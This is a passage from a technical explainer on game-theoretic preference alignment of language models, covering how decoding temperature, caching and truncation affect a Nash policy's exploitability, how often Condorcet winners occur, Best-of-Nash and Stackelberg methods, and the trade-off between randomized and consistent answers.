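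The one-half guarantee applies to a rival that chooses its response without seeing the model's. A rival that sees the response first can answer A with C, B with A and C with B, and so win 70% of the time. The best win rates of these two rivals against a policy π are

blind rival: max over y′ of ( sum over y of π(y) P(y′ ≻ y) ),

rival that sees the response: sum over y of π(y) × ( max over y′ of P(y′ ≻ y) ).

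Seeing the response never hurts the rival, because the rival can ignore it. In this cycle, a rival that sees the response wins 70% of the time whatever π is, so randomizing does not lower the rival's win rate.

A benchmark compares responses that two models wrote independently, so neither model has seen the other's response. The equilibrium guarantee doesn't cover opponents that have seen the response they compete against, such as a second model that edits the first model's draft or a user who reads an answer and asks for a better one.

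One sampled response per prompt is enough for the guarantee to hold against a rival that answers without seeing it, because the win rate is an average over the responses the policy could give. But the policy must sample from its trained distribution, and the rival must not be able to predict the result. Over 1,000 different prompts with preference cycles, the equilibrium policy would usually win between 47% and 53% of its matches, but a user who asks only one question doesn't benefit from this averaging.

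Caching makes the sampled response predictable. Suppose a service stores its response to a common prompt and returns it to everyone who sends that prompt again. If the stored response is A, the system's exploitability on that prompt rises from 0 to 0.2. A rival can discover the stored response by sending the prompt once. A fixed random seed has the same effect.

### Decoding settings change the policy

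Decoding settings act on the model's probabilities for the next token. A temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 1 the probabilities are unchanged, and lower temperatures favour the more likely tokens. Greedy decoding, the limit as T approaches zero, always picks the most likely token. Before the draw, truncated sampling discards all but the most likely tokens, keeping either a fixed number of them (top-k) or the smallest set whose total probability reaches a threshold (nucleus sampling).

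Each setting gives a different policy. The mixture (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) is nearly uniform and has an exploitability of 0.002. A system that always outputs its most likely response answers A every time, because A is one percentage point more likely than the others, a gap that could easily be a training error. This policy has an exploitability of 0.2.

Decoders apply the temperature to each token rather than to whole responses, which can give very different results. Suppose A begins with one word, while B and C both begin with another. The shared word has probability 0.66, so greedy decoding picks it and produces B or C, even though A is the most likely response. Finding the most likely response for certain could require searching a number of texts that grows exponentially with their length.

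| Temperature | Applied to whole responses (A, B, C) | Exploitability | Applied token by token (A, B, C) | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.340, 0.330, 0.330) | 0.002 | (0.340, 0.330, 0.330) | 0.002 |
| 0.7 | (0.343, 0.329, 0.329) | 0.003 | (0.279, 0.360, 0.360) | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | (0.403, 0.299, 0.299) | 0.021 | (0.001, 0.499, 0.499) | 0.100 |
| 0.001 | (1, 0, 0) | 0.200 | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.100 |

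The even split in the last row depends on B and C being exactly equally likely after their shared first word. If their probabilities were 0.501 and 0.499, sampling at a temperature of 0.001 would produce the more likely one 98% of the time, and exploitability would be close to 0.2. A token-level temperature of 0.7 changes even the exact uniform mixture to (0.271, 0.365, 0.365), which has an exploitability of 0.019.

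Tsai and colleagues, who reimplemented DNO, sampled responses at a temperature of 0.7 during training but evaluated the models at 0.001, which makes a policy almost deterministic. Even if training had reached the equilibrium at 0.7, the guarantee wouldn't have covered the policy they tested. To keep the guarantee, a developer has to deploy the model with the decoding settings that define its policy in the training game.

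Truncation can weaken the policy in a similar way. If A, B and C were single tokens, top-2 sampling would drop B or C. If it dropped C, the policy would become about (0.51, 0.49, 0), and a rival that always answers A would beat it 60% of the time. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 would keep all three tokens.

On other prompts, less randomness makes the policy harder to beat. If a model has a 0.1% chance of making an error at each token, about 10% of its 100-token responses contain one. A rival that always beats those responses gains almost five percentage points in win rate, and truncation may remove most of that gain. Lower temperatures also help when there is a Condorcet winner. If A beats C with probability 0.6 instead of losing to it, the policy (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) has an exploitability of 0.06, while always answering A has none. The best setting therefore depends on how many prompts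 have a Condorcet winner.

### How often the equilibrium has to mix

With a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium is a single response, and no alternative beats that response after the draw either. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove the converse when no two responses tie: without a Condorcet winner, every equilibrium has to mix, and it uses at least three responses. (This is a different team from the one that developed COMAL.)

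The equilibrium can always give the same response to a prompt even when some of the possible responses form a cycle. In one example by Liu and colleagues, three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats them all, so the equilibrium always gives the fourth. Counting prompts with cycles therefore overstates how often randomizing matters.

Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (September 2026) come closer to measuring the right quantity in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*. They used a preference model to compare every pair of responses in sets of 64 samples. In 73.8% of the sets, the response with the highest average win rate beat each of the other 63, so it was a Condorcet winner. This check was meant to explain experiments in which a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters wrote the responses and a preference model of the same size compared them. Hosseini and colleagues don't say which of their three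 datasets the figure comes from.

The other 26.2% is an upper limit on the share of sets without a Condorcet winner, because a Condorcet winner need not have the highest average win rate. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two of five people rank three responses 1, 2, 3, and the other three people rank them 3, 1, 2. Response 3 beats each alternative 60% of the time, but response 1 has the highest average win rate, 70%. But a winner among 64 samples may lose to a response outside the sample.

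Theory seems to predict far fewer Condorcet winners. Liu and colleagues study m people who each rank n responses at random. Every response has a fixed weight. Each person picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. If the weights stay within fixed bounds and m is at least three, the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as n grows. The probability of a Condorcet winner shrinks, up to logarithmic factors, as

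n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. That is 1/√n for three people, n^(−2/3) for five and 1/n for any even number. With three people and equal weights, the probability is about 2.8/√n for large n, or roughly 3% for 10,000 responses.

But this result keeps the number of people fixed while the number of responses grows. In a very large population of the same kind, the share who prefer one response to another is the first response's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which has no cycles, so the response with the largest weight is a Condorcet winner. The cycles in the theorem come from the individual quirks of a small panel. They matter for a preference model that reproduces the votes of a few annotators, but they are weak evidence that a large public has cyclic preferences.

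The bounds on the weights are also implausible for text. If the best response has ten times the weight of a string of gibberish, one person in eleven still prefers the gibberish. With enough such strings, some will win a majority on a small panel.

Two other measurements count cycles directly. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) compared answers from three models at a time on the AlpacaEval instructions. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences as judge were inconsistent with any ranking of the three answers on 4.0% to 8.5% of the instructions, depending on the models compared. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the range was 20.9% to 22.9%. Both judges are now old. GPT-4-Turbo's inconsistencies were most common when the three models were similarly good. Xu and colleagues traced part of the inconsistency to position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of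 where it appears in the prompt.

There was no cycle among 20 whole models when GPT-4-Turbo judged each pair in both orders. Cycles on individual prompts can cancel out in the average, so a round-robin between models, or between training rounds, may show no cycles even when many prompts have them.

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) compared 20 responses to each prompt, five from each of four models. A majority vote of five reward models, fitted to human ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, decided each comparison. The majority preferences contained a cycle on 57% of the prompts. This figure includes cycles among poor responses that the equilibrium policy would never produce. It also includes noise, since the reward models agreed with the human ratings on only 59% to 78% of held-out pairs.

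None of these studies had people compare every pair in a set of responses, so it is still unknown how often human preferences over model answers form cycles. For a rough estimate of how exploitable fixed answers are, suppose 26% of prompts have no Condorcet winner and the model gives the winner on all the others. If its answers to the cyclic prompts lose at most 70% of the time, its average exploitability is at most 0.26 × 0.2, or about 0.05. If they lose at most 55% of the time, it is at most 0.013. Randomizing may therefore make little difference to the average win rate, though on the cyclic prompts a fixed answer is no longer guaranteed to win at least half the time.

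### Solving a game over sampled candidates

Hosseini and colleagues compute an equilibrium when a prompt arrives, without training the model. Their Best-of-Nash method

1. draws N responses from an existing model;
2. uses a preference model to compare every pair;
3. solves the resulting N-by-N game with a linear program;
4. returns one response drawn from the equilibrium.

A policy over 64 candidates is a list of 64 probabilities, so the policies from many rounds of self-play are easy to average, unlike networks. The game is also far smaller, since log N is about 4, compared with 1,082 for all 100-token texts. A faster variant, Nash Mirror Descent, uses optimistic self-play and returns the averaged policy. Its theorem guarantees that after 177 rounds of arithmetic, no candidate wins more than 55% of the time against that policy. Most of the computation goes into preparing the game, which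 takes 64 responses and 2,016 comparisons for every prompt.

This guarantee covers only the sampled candidates, as judged by the preference model. To extend it to every response and to the true preferences, Hosseini and colleagues prove that Best-of-Nash has a duality gap of at most

3εC, if N is at least 4C log(2/ε).

Here ε is the preference model's root-mean-square error on pairs drawn from the base model, and C is one divided by the probability of the base model's rarest response. With three equally likely responses and an error of 0.01, 64 samples are enough, and no rival wins more than 54.5% of the time. For 100-token texts, C is at least 50,000^100, so the bound is useless. A better proof wouldn't help much, because Hosseini and colleagues also construct games in which no method can improve on the bound by more than a constant factor.

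A weaker guarantee does hold for real text. Suppose we draw 65 responses and set one aside at random. If the equilibrium over all 65 doesn't use that response, it is also an equilibrium over the other 64, and the response beats it at most half the time. So if equilibria are unique, the chance that a fresh response beats the Best-of-Nash policy more than half the time is at most k/65, where k is the average number of responses the equilibrium over all 65 uses. This is under 5% for k = 3. The bound applies to a single response drawn from the same base model, but not to responses from a stronger model or from a model that searches for a winning response.

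In experiments with 100 prompts per dataset, a judge model compared the chosen responses with reference answers.

| Dataset | One sample | Highest average win rate of 64 | Best-of-Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9% | 72.5% | 73.5% |
| HelpSteer2 (general help) | 44.1% | 67.9% | 68.8% |
| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 23.9% | 45.7% | 48.8% |

Selecting from 64 responses helped a lot, but solving the game added only one to three points, which could be chance with 100 prompts. We would expect a small gain if both methods usually pick the same Condorcet winner. The test also uses a fixed opponent, so it doesn't show whether Best-of-Nash is harder to exploit on the prompts where the two methods pick differently.

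### A second policy that sees the first response

Pásztor and colleagues include the rival that sees the response in the game itself. In Stackelberg learning, a Leader gives a response, and a Follower reads it and tries to give a better one. Without KL penalties, the Leader gains nothing by randomizing. Its best choice is the response whose worst defeat is narrowest:

y* = arg max over y of ( min over y′ of P(y ≻ y′) ).

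Suppose 35% of people rank the responses A, B, C, 40% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time, and C beats A 65% of the time. The Nash equilibrium gives A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.3 and C with probability 0.2, while the Leader always answers B.

| Policy | Worst win rate against a blind rival | Worst win rate against a rival that sees the response |
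|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 50% | 34.5% |
| Its most likely response, always A | 35% | 35% |
| The Leader's choice, always B | 40% | 40% |

The Nash policy is best against rivals that can't see its response, and the Leader's policy is best against rivals that can. Always choosing the Nash policy's most likely response is worse than the Leader's choice against both kinds of rival. A developer who needs one consistent answer should therefore compare how badly each response loses to its strongest rival response, instead of just lowering the temperature.

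The training algorithm updates both roles at once, with larger steps for the Follower. For language models, a single network plays both roles, and the Follower's prompt contains the Leader's response and a request to improve it. The general convergence guarantee covers only the average of the iterates, as in self-play. Pásztor and colleagues leave a last-iterate guarantee to future work.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, with the five reward models as the judge. The Leader roughly tied with a model trained by Nash-MD. The Follower's revisions beat the Leader's answers 60.5% of the time, but the Follower had seen those answers, so this win rate doesn't measure exploitability in the ordinary game.

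The Follower's revisions also beat the Nash-MD model's answers 59.4% of the time. The Follower had seen only its own Leader's answer, not the Nash-MD model's, so this win rate implies that the Nash-MD model's exploitability under the training judge is at least about 0.09. With larger models, the Follower's win rate fell to 51.1% at 1.5 billion parameters and 49.3% at 3 billion.

In a larger test with an 8-billion-parameter model, revising the answers raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 35.0% to 44.6%, but accuracy on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, fell from 71.7% to 61.9%. A judge may therefore prefer the revised answer even when it follows the user's instructions less closely.

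### Several responses for one user

A service can also show several responses and let the user choose. If the three rankings in the A, B and C cycle are equally common, a user who likes A best has about a 70% chance of seeing A in three independent draws from the uniform Nash policy. Pásztor and colleagues point out that an ideal Follower does better, because it moves each time to the response that beats the last one and so shows all three within three steps.

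A Condorcet winner removes the problem of cycles, but it can make extra draws from the Nash policy useless. If 51% of people prefer A to B and the rest prefer B, the Nash policy always answers A. After 100 draws, 49% of users still haven't seen the answer they prefer. Cai and Zheng prove that, for any number of draws k, there are populations in which the chance that a user finds one of the k responses at least as good as a rival's single response is arbitrarily close to one half.

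Cai and Zheng show that other policies can raise this chance to k/(k + 1), which is 75% for three draws and 90% for nine, and that no method can guarantee more in general. They obtain such a policy from a game with k + 1 players, in which each player submits one response and wins if the user prefers it to all the others. If all players use the same policy, they have equal chances of winning, so each wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time. At a symmetric equilibrium, no player can win more often by switching policies. A rival with one response therefore beats all k draws from the equilibrium policy at most 1/(k + 1) of the time.

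A policy designed to give k responses is a poor choice for a service that shows only one. Cai and Zheng guarantee that a single draw from it has a win rate of at least 1/(k + 1), which is only 25% when k = 3. The policy is also harder to find, because there is no general proof that self-play with more than two players converges to an equilibrium, and Cai and Zheng's finite-time guarantee requires storing past policies.

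### Should the same question get different answers?

One argument for randomizing is that any fixed answer to a prompt with cyclic preferences is arbitrary. Halpern and colleagues note that a deterministic policy has to break the cycle somewhere, while the equilibrium reflects the disagreement by spreading its probability over the competing responses. Liu and colleagues add that a model that always gives the same response can unfairly suppress minority preferences, especially when a prompt asks for an opinion. If the model randomizes, people with less common views sometimes get the answer they prefer.

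This is a good argument for some randomness, but the Nash equilibrium doesn't give each group its proportional share. When there are only two responses, a minority of 49% never gets the one it prefers. In the population of 35%, 40% and 25%, the equilibrium gives A half the time, although more people rank B first. A policy that picks a random person and gives their favourite response would be proportional, with probabilities (0.35, 0.40, 0.25). Its worst win rate against a blind rival is 47%, only three points below the equilibrium's. Someone who mainly wants proportional treatment may reasonably prefer the proportional policy.

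The main objection to randomizing is inconsistency, and Pásztor and colleagues argue that random answers are undesirable where users need reliable ones. Two people who ask whether they should report a colleague's mistake could get opposite advice by chance, and someone who asks twice could get both answers. Questions with a clear correct answer are less of a problem, because a competent judge prefers that answer to all others and the equilibrium always gives it. But some cycles come from the judge's errors, such as the position bias that Xu and colleagues found, and randomizing then reproduces those errors instead of representing anyone's values.

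A service could reduce the inconsistency by sampling one response for each user and prompt and storing it. Each user would then get the same response whenever they repeated a prompt, while the population would still receive the equilibrium mixture. The one-half guarantee would still hold against rivals that have no access to the stored responses.

A developer can also look for a better response. An answer that explains the disagreement and sets out the case for A, B and C is also a candidate in the game. If the judge prefers this answer to each of the three one-sided ones, and no other response beats it, then it is a Condorcet winner and the model doesn't need to randomize.
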